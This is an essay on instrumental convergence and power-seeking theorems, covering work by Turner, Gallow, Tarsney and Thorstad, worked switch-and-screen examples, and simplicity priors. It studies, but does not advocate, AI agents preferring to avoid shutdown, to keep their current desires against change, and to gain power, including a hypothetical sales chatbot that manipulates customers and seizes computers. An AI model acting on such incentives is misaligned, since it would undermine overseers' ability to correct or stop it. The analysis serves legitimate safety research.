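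The gap widens as the episode gets longer. With ten presses instead of three, there are still three possible final screens, so the share for final screens stays at 2/3. But the nine presses after "on" can produce 2⁹ = 512 sequences of screens, while only one sequence can follow "off", so the share for observation histories rises to 512/513.

Turner's example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it starts by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects the image. If the image is 100 by 100 pixels, an agent that starts by flipping the second pixel can then choose among 10,000 pixels at each of the 49 remaining steps, which gives 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories. Dying is better than flipping the second pixel for only about one in 10¹⁹⁶ of the shuffled versions of any utility function without ties.

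The previous section described Ngo's argument that sensible goals often concern whole trajectories, like the author's wish that somebody will read her book every year. Turner's calculation suggests that such goals strengthen the case for instrumental convergence when they concern what the agent observes along the way, even though they are harder to specify than goals about a final state. A utility function over observation histories can reward a particular screen at the fourth step, even if the screen has changed by the end. There are many more such functions than functions over final screens, and shutdown rules out nearly everything they could reward.

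Turner therefore suggested that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. That holds in small environments, where the share of utility functions favouring "on" may be only 2/3 for final states and can rise a lot when histories are counted instead. In a large environment with a million final states after "on" and one after "off", the share for final states is already above 99.9999%, so counting histories would make little practical difference.

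A reader of Turner's work pointed out that something similar happens in chess. Chess programs usually search a number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. In one experiment, the evaluation function assigned random scores unrelated to chess. Versions of the program that searched further ahead still consistently beat those that didn't, by choosing moves that gave their pieces more freedom. The reader's explanation was that the branch with the most positions is the most likely to contain the most extreme random score, so the program chooses moves that keep its options open.

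### Adding the agent's own presses

When utility functions also score the presses, they are defined over eight action-observation histories, four after "off" and four after "on". Each history can be paired with the one that differs only in the first press, so 0, 0, 1 goes with 1, 0, 1. If "off" is strictly best under a utility function, swapping the utilities within each pair makes "on" strictly best, because the highest utility now belongs to a history after "on". Swapping again restores the original function, so each utility function that favours "off" is matched with exactly one that favours "on", and the two options are always favoured equally often.

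Turner's proof applies the same argument to a larger environment. If a deterministic world has the same number of actions at every step, the possible histories form a tree whose branches all have the same shape. For any two actions at the same step, one can swap the utilities of the histories that follow them. No action can therefore be favoured by a majority of the functions in any orbit, at any step. In the switch example, if no utilities tie, each of the eight sequences of presses is best for exactly one eighth of the functions. Turner concluded that agents with random utility functions of this kind would seem to twitch at random.

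| What the utility function scores | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Share favouring "on" | Share with ten presses | Turner's ranking of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 512/513 | strong |
| Final screens | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | moderate |
| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nonexistent |

Adding detail to the outcomes first strengthens the pull towards "on" and then removes it, because the two additions split different outcomes. Recording the intermediate screens splits the outcomes after "on" but leaves the blank history as a single outcome. Also recording the presses splits the blank history into four but adds no outcomes after "on", because the screens there already show what the agent pressed.

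The functions that favour "on" are still included, because any utility function over observation histories is also a utility function over action-observation histories that ignores the presses. It gives the same utility to all four histories that begin with "off". Shuffling its eight values among the eight histories usually breaks this equality. If the four equal values differ from the other four, which also differ from each other, only one shuffled version in 70 keeps the equal values on the "off" side. In the rest, utility depends on which buttons a switched-off agent presses. "On" keeps its advantage among the functions that ignore those presses, but they are a small minority.

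Turner explains the change by pointing out that a shuffling argument works only if the shuffled functions still belong to the set under discussion. The swap that balances "on" and "off" always produces another permitted function when utility may depend on actions. It usually doesn't when utility may depend only on observations, so the balance no longer holds.

Restricting the set of functions can also prevent the theorems from showing that most functions favour one option. Suppose an agent must finish at either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on a map, and its reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. If both weights are positive, it goes to the first point, and if both are negative, it goes to the second. Swapping the weights changes neither choice. All the functions in an orbit therefore favour the same point, but that point differs between orbits, so neither point is the choice of most functions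 in Turner's sense.

The line between observing and acting also depends on what the agent can see. If the blank screen displayed the agent's last press in one corner, the agent would observe its own presses. There would then be eight observation histories, and the share would fall from 4/5 to 1/2. Turner also notes that if the laws of nature are reversible and the agent sees the complete state of the world, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Even state-based utility functions then behave like functions over action-observation histories. This is another form of the physicist's objection to Ngo. It is weaker for an agent with a camera than for an omniscient one, because reversible physics doesn't remove the incentive to seek power if the agent sees only part of the world.

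### Coherent preferences

Turner then connected these results to the debate about coherence. In his theorems he counts utility functions, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences over lotteries, so he defined orbits for preferences too. He shuffles an agent's preferences by relabelling the outcomes in every lottery and leaving everything else unchanged.

Suppose an agent likes a blank final screen best, then 0, then 1, and is indifferent between a certain 0 and an even chance of blank or 1. Its utilities for blank, 0 and 1 can be written as 1, 1/2 and 0. Swapping "blank" and "1" in these preferences gives an agent that likes 1 best, then 0, then blank, with the same indifference, and its utilities for blank and 1 are swapped too. Turner proved that shuffling the outcomes in any coherent preferences gives preferences that are also coherent, and that the new utility function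 is a shuffled version of the old one. Each utility function is unique only up to its zero point and unit, but changing those never changes which option is best.

All the shares therefore carry over to coherent preference orderings. If no outcomes tie, the share of orderings in each orbit that favour "on" is two thirds over final screens, four fifths over observation histories and half over action-observation histories. Turner concluded that coherence is sometimes evidence that an agent will prefer to stay alive and keep its options open, but that coherence over action-observation histories is evidence of nothing. The AI researcher Abram Demski thought this finally gave the argument about goal-directedness a precise basis, because it separates coherent preferences that produce the behaviour people expect of agents from those that look like noise.

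If we had expected the agent to press a button at random, learning that it has coherent preferences over final screens raises the chance of "on" from 1/2 to 2/3. This increase depends almost entirely on knowing that the preferences are over final screens. Every deterministic policy is coherent over action-observation histories, so learning that an agent is coherent in that sense can't change our expectations. Shah made much the same point to Turner, arguing that coherence is not enough without a further assumption, such as the existence of some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner answered that any coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent over, so he wasn't adding an assumption. Shah thought, probably correctly, that they were now debating the meaning of "assumption".

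### When a switched-off agent stops pressing

The even split over action-observation histories depends on the presses the agent keeps making after "off". Turner's pixel-flipping agent also keeps acting after it dies. Its actions no longer affect the image, but they still count as actions.

If the record instead ends when the machine loses power, "off" leads to a single action-observation history, with one press and one blank screen, while "on" still leads to four. Each of the five histories is equally likely to have the highest utility, so the share of utility functions that favour "on" returns to 4/5, even though the functions can still depend on actions in any way. If the machine can press one more button before it shuts down, "off" leads to two histories and "on" to four, so the share is 2/3.

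Turner's theorem for action-observation histories is therefore correct for the environments he describes, but it doesn't cover shutdown in the ordinary sense, where the agent can no longer choose actions. It covers an agent that loses its influence over the world but can still act freely, like a prisoner who can pace a cell in any pattern. If the utility functions are spread evenly, the patterns of pacing are worth as much on average as anything the prisoner could do outside.

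The same point came up when Turner and his critic argued about logs. The critic imagined a robot in a room with a security camera, whose recordings are part of the state, and argued that the camera serves as a list of the robot's actions. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer influence the recording, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction return. An action log would have to go on recording the choices of a robot that no longer existed. The critic then proposed a robot sealed in a box with the camera inside. That robot can still choose its actions, so the even split does apply to it. Destruction and confinement look equally bad to anyone who wants the robot to get something done, but they give opposite results when one counts utility functions over actions.

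### When chance is involved

All the shares so far assume a world without chance. Turner and colleagues also prove their theorems for random environments, but they note that irregular randomness can make the required symmetries hard to find. The critic illustrated this with a version of Pac-Man in which one ghost moves at random. Running into a ghost is certain to lead to one particular final screen. Surviving can lead to many screens, but the player can't guarantee any particular one, because each screen also shows where the random ghost ended up. The options after surviving therefore contain no exact copy of the option of dying, so the theorem doesn't apply.

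Turner expected environments that are nearly symmetrical to nearly obey the theorems. For the final screens of the switch example, that is easy to check. Suppose the last press after "on" produces the right screen 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that "off" is worse than some fixed value is equal to that value. The probability that "on" is better is therefore the average value of pressing "on". The higher of two uniform numbers averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so this is

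0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.663,

which is barely below 2/3.

The even split breaks more easily for utility functions over action-observation histories, because it depends on the possible histories after "off" exactly matching those after "on". Swapping everything after one with everything after the other still works if both are followed by a fair coin flip, but fails if only one is.

In a simple example environment, an agent makes two button presses. If the first is "off", the agent sees a fixed observation, and if it is "on", the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip. The agent then presses one of two buttons, so there are two possible histories after "off" and four after "on". Each of the six histories has a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

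After "off", the agent picks the better of two histories. Call its utility A. The chance that both utilities are below a number x is x × x, so

P(A < x) = x².

After "on", the agent picks the better of two histories for heads, with utility B, and the better of two for tails, with utility C. The value of pressing "on" is (B + C)/2. B and C each have an average of 2/3, and their squares have an average of 1/2. Therefore

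P("off" is better) = 1 − average of [(B + C)/2]²
= 1 − ¼ × (1/2 + 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/2)
= 1 − 17/36
= 19/36,

or about 53%. The pull now goes slightly towards "off".

Both presses have an average value of 2/3, but the value of "off" varies more. An agent that presses "on" can't choose how the coin lands, so it gets a mixture of a good result for heads and a good result for tails, which tends to lie near 2/3. Pressing "off" gives the better of two uniform numbers, which is above 2/3 with probability 5/9. So "off" is usually slightly better, but when it is worse, it tends to be worse by more.

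This tilt depends on the uniform distribution. If each utility were the square of a uniform number, each press would be better half the time. If it were the fourth power, so that most histories were worth almost nothing and a few were worth a lot, "off" would be better only about 46% of the time.

The orbits also don't all favour the same press. Suppose one of the six histories is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The valuable history comes after "on" in four of the six cases, so "on" is better in most of them. Now suppose two histories are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. There are fifteen ways to place the two valuable histories. In nine, at least one comes after "off", so "off" is worth 1 and "on" is worth at most 1/2. In the other six, both come after "on", so "off" is worth 0 and "on" is better. "Off" is therefore better in most of the fifteen cases. So in this environment, it isn't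 true in Turner's sense that most utility functions favour either press.

Turner guessed that the random case would also show no interesting instrumental convergence over action-observation histories, but said it depended on the details. The calculation is consistent with his guess, since the tilt is small and can go either way. But it also means that "no action is ever favoured" has been proved only for regular worlds and remains a conjecture for irregular ones.

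### Who decides what counts as a state?

The share of utility functions that favour keeping options open depends so heavily on what the outcomes include that it may reflect the modeller's choices more than the agent. The critic raised this objection with Turner, using the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model's states include the content of the blog, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The states then form a regular tree, and all states at the same stage have the same power when rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the states exclude the blog, some choices give the student much more power than others, even though the student's prospects are the same in both models.

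Turner once accepted this objection, but rejected it in *MDPs are not subjective*. A program that plays Pac-Man receives a specific input, such as the image on the screen, and sends out specific actions. Turner argues that this interface, together with the rules of the game, determines what the states are. Someone who claims that the "game over" screen is secretly five googolplex different states, so that most reward functions would favour dying, is making a false claim about the input the program receives. If it were true, people could also write reward functions that told all those endings apart. Turner grants that we may not know what interface a future system will have, but argues that this doesn't entitle us to imagine any interface we like.

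Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reason. He said that the world does determine the rest once someone has chosen the interface, but that "the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". He offered a version of Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Because survival is now a single state, avoiding the ghost no longer keeps more options open than running into it. Likewise, if the agent in the switch example can tell only whether the final screen is blank or lit, each side has one outcome, and the share of utility functions that favours "on" is 1/2. A very coarse description can therefore remove the tendency to favour power as completely as a very fine one.

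Shimi doubted that designers would choose either extreme. They want a model simple enough to use and detailed enough for the agent to perform well, and he expected that reasonable compromises would mostly agree about power. Turner said he had never claimed there was only one correct interface. His approach was to list the interfaces people might plausibly build, work out what the theorems imply for each, and weigh the results. He suspected that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but wasn't yet ready to claim this.

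Turner and Shimi therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Turner is right that redescribing an existing system's inputs cannot change the result, because those inputs are a matter of fact. For a system that nobody has built, the forecast depends on a guess about its design, which is where Shimi located the subjective step. The interface also determines only which differences a reward function could respond to, not which ones a trained system would respond to. Turner's later work, including *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal.

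The critic raised a harder case, a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, and those messages still count, then its power is the same whatever it writes. Turner agreed and said that optimal chatbots in this environment would have no common tendencies.

The critic found this hard to believe. If the chatbot's reward is the money that the customer pays, a sufficiently capable one might manipulate the customer, take over most of the world's computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this example involved one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most of them. He also questioned what could threaten the chatbot, since nothing that happens in the environment as described can increase or reduce its ability to write. The chatbot fills a series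 of slots with text, and a random reward function over the contents of those slots gives no reason to prefer one text to another.

The critic turned out to have in mind a much richer state, which records the location of every atom in a world like ours. Turner didn't think this made the argument work. If each series of messages leads to its own arrangement of atoms, the states still form a regular tree.

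The critic's best argument was that one can add a log of the agent's past actions to any environment, however complicated, without affecting anything else. If Turner was right, adding the log would eliminate instrumental convergence, which seemed absurd. Turner agreed that it would, but didn't think this was absurd. The log doesn't change which actions best serve any existing goal, so reward functions that don't depend on it favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. It only adds an enormous number of new reward functions that do depend on it, and these have no shared tendency to favour survival or shutdown.

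The critic wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has them, while Turner was counting every utility function that the states allow. A salesperson that wants money will behave the same way whether or not it keeps an unread blog. The blog changes Turner's count only because some of the functions counted depend only on what the blog says.

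## What a uniform distribution over utility functions says about real agents

Turner's theorems give the share of utility functions that favour an action. To turn that share into a forecast about an AI system, we also have to assume that the system is equally likely to have each utility function. This assumption relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another. But the probabilities the principle gives depend on how you list the possibilities.

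### Listing the possibilities

The classic illustration is a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which the 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* applies to AI. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

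Suppose we pick the line's two ends at random on the circle. If one end sits at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the arc between the other two corners, so the chance is 1/3. If we instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the point must fall in the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it must fall in a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4. All three methods spread probability evenly, but the first does so over endpoints, the second over distances from the center, and the third over midpoints.

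The switch example has the same problem, since the share of utility functions that favor "on" is 2/3, 4/5 or 1/2, depending on which outcomes we list. Someone who dismisses the 4/5 because it depends on an arbitrary list can't cite the 1/2 as evidence that AI systems won't seek power, because it depends on such a list too. Turner's orbits don't solve this problem, because we need a list of outcomes before we can shuffle utilities among them.

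A commenter on the forum post defended a looser form of counting, arguing that nearly every way of spreading probability over goals gives very little to goals that are good for people, unless someone builds in specific information to favour them. The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that of all the possible strands of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it wasn't hard for evolution to produce clever animals with legs. The commenter's defence is also weaker for power-seeking than for friendliness, because in the switch example, whether there is a majority at all depends on the list.

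A neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples provides a more exact comparison. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions that assign a sum to every pair. Of those that fit the 992 examples, almost all get nearly every other sum wrong. Anyone who relied on counting functions would have expected the network to fail on new sums. That might have been a reasonable first guess for someone who knew nothing about how networks learn, but the network did well.

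The AI researcher Nora Belrose rejects counting arguments about AI goals, but thinks the most plausible way to defend them combines two ideas. The first is the philosopher Michael Huemer's restriction of the principle of indifference, which allows an even spread of probability only over the most basic factors that explain a result. For instance, if a machine draws lines across a circle by throwing two darts at the circle's edge, we should spread probability evenly over the points where the darts land. The second is goal realism, the view that an AI system has a goal as a distinct part of its workings. If training had to fill that part with some goal, an even spread over the possible goals would at least be a spread over something real, but Belrose thinks AI systems have no such part.

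### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts an even spread over utility functions for the sake of argument to see what it would imply. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a score to every way the world could go. He assumes that every world has the same expected score, that a world is as likely to score a given amount above that expectation as below it, and that learning one world's score gives us no information about the others.

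Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices. He reasons that an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, and that the description of a world should include the break so that it doesn't rule out this preference. His worlds are therefore much like action-observation histories, and his first results resemble Shah's and Turner's. For any act the agent could choose, infinitely many desires make it the single best one. For any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

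When there are three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the value of each world follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The expected utility of an act whose result is certain has a standard deviation of σ. For an act that tosses a fair coin between two results, it is about 0.71σ, because good and bad results partly cancel out. If an agent can choose one certain act or either of two coin tosses, each with its own pair of results, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and worst equally often, while each toss is best about 32% of the time. Gallow proves that when there are n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

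The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a, but in an outcome that also includes the change and so has its own random value. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one, so keeping them is best two thirds of the time.

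A similar calculation produces the third bias, towards acts that leave more choices for later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days, it waits nine times out of ten. This is also why "on" is optimal for 4/5 of utility functions over action-observation histories when "off" ends the episode.

That last bias can be large without favouring survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible plans than stopping does, so the agent will probably play. Assuming desires are drawn from a bell curve, about 64% of agents that pick the best overall plan will start by pulling the trigger, even with at most two rounds.

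Gallow finds no general bias towards staying alive, becoming more intelligent, improving technology or acquiring resources. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. He also doubts that the three biases favour wiping out humanity. Such a plan would depend on how people reacted, which is hard to predict. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on us.

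He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best, because an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and one billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The best objection came from a reader of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, who imagined a world made of 1,000 numbers that an agent edits over a million steps. An ordinary edit changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends its first step on better technology, each later edit can change a number by 0.1. Gallow's theorem compares whole plans, and any two plans may well be equally likely to beat each other. Instrumental convergence could still hold, because nearly every agent's best plan could start with the better technology.

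Gallow had answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing to two opposing biases. Power-seeking plans may be more numerous, but they may also be less predictable, and he did not know which bias was stronger. The reader then removed chance from the example and kept the number of actions the same, so that neither bias would apply.

The reader was right to distinguish plans from first actions, but the example also needs a different assumption about desires. Turner's even split still applies to the example if the values of complete histories are independent, so the better technology helps only if the agent values similar worlds similarly. Suppose an agent on a line can move one step left, one step right, ten steps left or ten steps right. A long move is best half the time if the four destinations have unrelated values, but it is always best if the agent wants to get as far left as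 possible or as far right as possible.

Other readers objected to the independence assumption for much the same reason. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips would presumably be almost as pleased with 999. If similar worlds have similar values, resources can help by making bigger changes possible, even if they don't increase the number of choices. Gallow's calculations are correct for independent values, but they probably understate how strongly the kinds of goals we can imagine an AI system having would favor acquiring resources. He asked his critics which distribution he should have used instead, and nobody gave him a complete answer.

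### Ranking options by power

Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion while assuming less about how utilities are distributed. He requires only the shuffling condition described earlier, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Utilities don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. He measures an agent's power in a situation by the lotteries over outcomes it could bring about from there.

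On his simplest definition, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with random goals will choose the more powerful situation more than half the time, because it can never do worse there and does better for some goals. On a stricter definition, the agent must be able to improve on every lottery in the less powerful situation, whichever outcomes it prefers. Every agent with any preferences will then choose the more powerful situation.

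Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it true but uninteresting that power is useful. If power is the ability to get what you want at no cost, it is useful in the same trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what an agent would give up. If one situation is strictly better than another, any agent with preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

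He thinks this partly vindicates the usual list of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, in which it does nothing. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by sitting still, and it usually has others to choose from. But this argument works only if outcomes don't include the agent's actions. If they do, sitting still and being destroyed are different outcomes, and neither agent's set of lotteries includes the other's.

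Tarsney's looser definition lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing situations. We can then rank "on" above "off" when the outcomes are final screens. If the outcomes are action-observation histories and the presses continue after "off", each side is a relabelled copy of the other, so the two are equally powerful. His definitions therefore still require us to choose a list of outcomes.

Even with a fixed list, he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two situations. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

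| The agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants the power to prevent a disaster, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Which situation gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't learn that by shuffling utilities among the outcomes.

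Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can prevent the worst and secure the best, so no agent prefers any other situation. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a real chance of dominating the world. He thinks it is much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying to is risky and rules out a quiet life.

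The best reply to his positive results, which he largely accepts, is that real choices are rarely so neat, because nearly everything an agent does rules out something else. He also notes that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. It is certainly impossible if outcomes include the agent's actions, because an agent whose first action was to press "on" can never bring about a history that starts with "off", however powerful it becomes.

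Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so such tastes might not change which option it is more likely to choose. Suppose the results of pressing "on" are worth 1 more to an agent than the results of pressing "off", and the agent also has a taste for or against pressing "on" itself, drawn uniformly from between −10 and 10. The agent will dislike pressing "on" by more than 1, and so press "off", 45% of the time, and will press "on" the other 55%.

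This is quite different from Turner's even split, although both involve preferences about actions. In Turner's case, an agent's utility for getting a result one way is unrelated to its utility for getting the same result another way. Tarsney's agent keeps its ordinary goals and also has preferences about actions, so its incentive to seek power gets weaker but doesn't disappear. Most people are more like Tarsney's agent. Someone who hates lying still wants money, usually as much as anyone else does.

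### How much power, and at what cost?

Thorstad distinguishes between the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He accepts the first but thinks that neither informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish the third.

Each step adds something that a count of goals leaves out. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with any goal; for example, an agent could seek it to be in the best position to save the whales.

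Thorstad tests the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state in Turner's examples with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can't leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the switch example, if "off" led to a choice of 98 dreams and "on" still led to two final screens, only 2% of utility functions without ties would favour "on".

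Thorstad argues that both possible responses are awkward for Turner. If agents would go to Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. Turner's usual defence, that the agent's interface determines the states, doesn't help because Dreamland is a real addition to the environment.

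The second response is surely right. An agent that wants paperclips won't choose Dreamland just because we add more possible dreams to it. Dreamland is therefore a serious problem for using Turner's count to predict what real agents will do, but it gives us no reason to expect them to accept shutdown.

Thorstad also asks why shuffled versions of an agent's values should matter, since the agent acts on the values it has. Perhaps the idea is that the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values instead. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, and assigns these utilities of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to shuffle those numbers. But it isn't luck that he doesn't rob her, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

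In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he made the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems. He says the theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgement, and that anyone who thinks it is hard for designers to choose well must argue for that separately.

The best reply is that Thorstad's example assumes his upbringing gave him decent values. We are confident that he won't rob the old lady because we know a lot about how people come to have values, and we know far less about how AI systems do. Tarsney uses instrumental convergence to make a more modest argument. He argues that if agents with most goals would pursue power, and an agent's goals are hard to check before release, then we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent won't pursue power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the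 first superintelligent agent would pursue power is more than enough to worry about.

Thorstad does have some evidence about AI systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do when it had something to gain, because a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

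### Favouring simple goals

Turner suggested to his critic an alternative to the uniform distribution, which is to give more weight to simpler utility functions. He said the goals that people might give an agent are very structured and don't look like random preferences over sequences of actions. He therefore expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice, perhaps because of a preference for simple functions, even though it disappears when every function over action histories counts equally.

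One way to make this precise is to halve a function's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 presses, so a typical function that gives 0 or 1 to each sequence takes about a million bits to describe, while "the number of times the agent presses 1" takes only a few words. The simplicity weighting therefore gives almost no probability to the million-bit functions that make up nearly all of a uniform distribution.

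But some simple functions are about actions. An agent that wants always to press 1 starts the switch example by pressing "on", but only because 1 is the "on" button. An agent that wants always to press 0 has an equally simple goal and switches itself off. Neither wants power for its own sake. If swapping the two buttons never changes the length of a description, functions that depend only on the presses favour "on" and "off" equally overall.

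Functions of the world's state can break this tie. If wanting a blank screen, a 0 and a 1 are equally simple goals, two thirds of them favour "on". If half of the total probability went to goals like these and half to goals about presses alone, "on" would get

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12,

or about 58%. But a blank screen may well be easier to describe than a screen with a particular number on it. If it saves two bits, it gets four times the weight of each of the others, and the share of final-screen goals that favour "on" falls to one third. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour shutdown too.

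In a richer world this seems less likely. Many simple goals, such as making paperclips or earning money, require a working agent. Turner found it hard to think of simple state-based goals that didn't, apart from placing the highest value on dying.

Simple goals about actions can also give an agent a reason to stay on, depending on how we state them. Suppose "off" ends the episode. An agent that wants to press 0 as many times as possible gets only one press if it starts with 0, because that switches the machine off. If it starts with 1, the machine turns on and it can then press 0 twice. So it starts with 1, even though it doesn't care about pressing 1 or about anything on the screen. An agent that wants never to press 1 has a goal that is about as simple, but it switches itself off because it has no use for more time.

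We can also limit how much weighting by simplicity favours "on" in the version where the agent keeps pressing after "off". Every utility function that favours "on" has a twin that favours "off". To get the twin's score for a history, we change the first press, work out what the screen would have shown, and apply the original function. The twin's description is therefore longer than the original's by at most the length of this instruction. If the instruction takes 3 bits, the twin has at least an eighth of the original's probability, so "on" can get at most 8/9 of the total, ignoring ties. If it takes 10 bits, the limit is 1,024/1,025. The same limits apply to "off". Weighting by simplicity therefore allows a strong bias towards power but doesn't guarantee one.

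The length of a description also depends on the language. If a language has a short word for a button and no word for money, goals about buttons will be simpler than goals about money. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one language into the other. But a difference of only 20 bits changes a probability by a factor of about a million. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* proposed drawing goals at random with shorter ones more likely, but the post's writer doubted that any one encoding was privileged. Choosing a language therefore raises much of the same trouble as choosing a list of outcomes.

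Turner's remark about structure doesn't depend on any of this. People usually build machines to get something done, like selling a product or cleaning a room, and most such goals are easier to achieve with more time and resources. This is a fact about what people want, and it would be true even if those goals took thousands of pages to describe. But it applies to a trained system only if training gives the system the goal its designers intended, or at least another goal about results.

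## When a utility function explains behaviour and when it only restates it

Weighting goals by simplicity is one way to guess what goals a future system will have. Simplicity can also help test whether a utility function explains the behaviour of a system that people can already observe. One reader of Shah's essay called a utility function fitted to behaviour afterwards a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The usual fix for the triviality problem is to accept a utility function as an explanation only if it is much shorter than a full account of the behaviour, or if it predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

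### Counting bits

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two possible observations at each of 20 steps. Before its first action it has observed nothing, before its second it has had one of two observations, and before its twentieth it has had one of 2¹⁹ sequences of them. A deterministic policy needs an action for every case, which makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

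choices between two actions. An arbitrary policy therefore takes about a million bits to specify. (This ignores situations that the agent could reach only by disobeying its own policy. Including them raises the total to about 367 billion.)

Few policies have a description much shorter than the full list. There are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. Shah's utility function gives a point for each action that follows the policy, so it has to contain the policy and is no shorter. If a policy has no short description, no other utility function that singles it out can be much shorter either, because "do whatever scores highest on this function in this environment" would then be a short description of the policy.

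A robot might instead have the goal of getting the second observation as often as possible. In a complicated environment, the best policy for this goal might need a different response to almost every sequence of observations. A one-line statement of the goal, together with a model of the environment, would then generate a million choices, and the utility function would explain them. But a utility function only lengthens the description of a robot that always presses 0, or of Fernandez's twitching robot.

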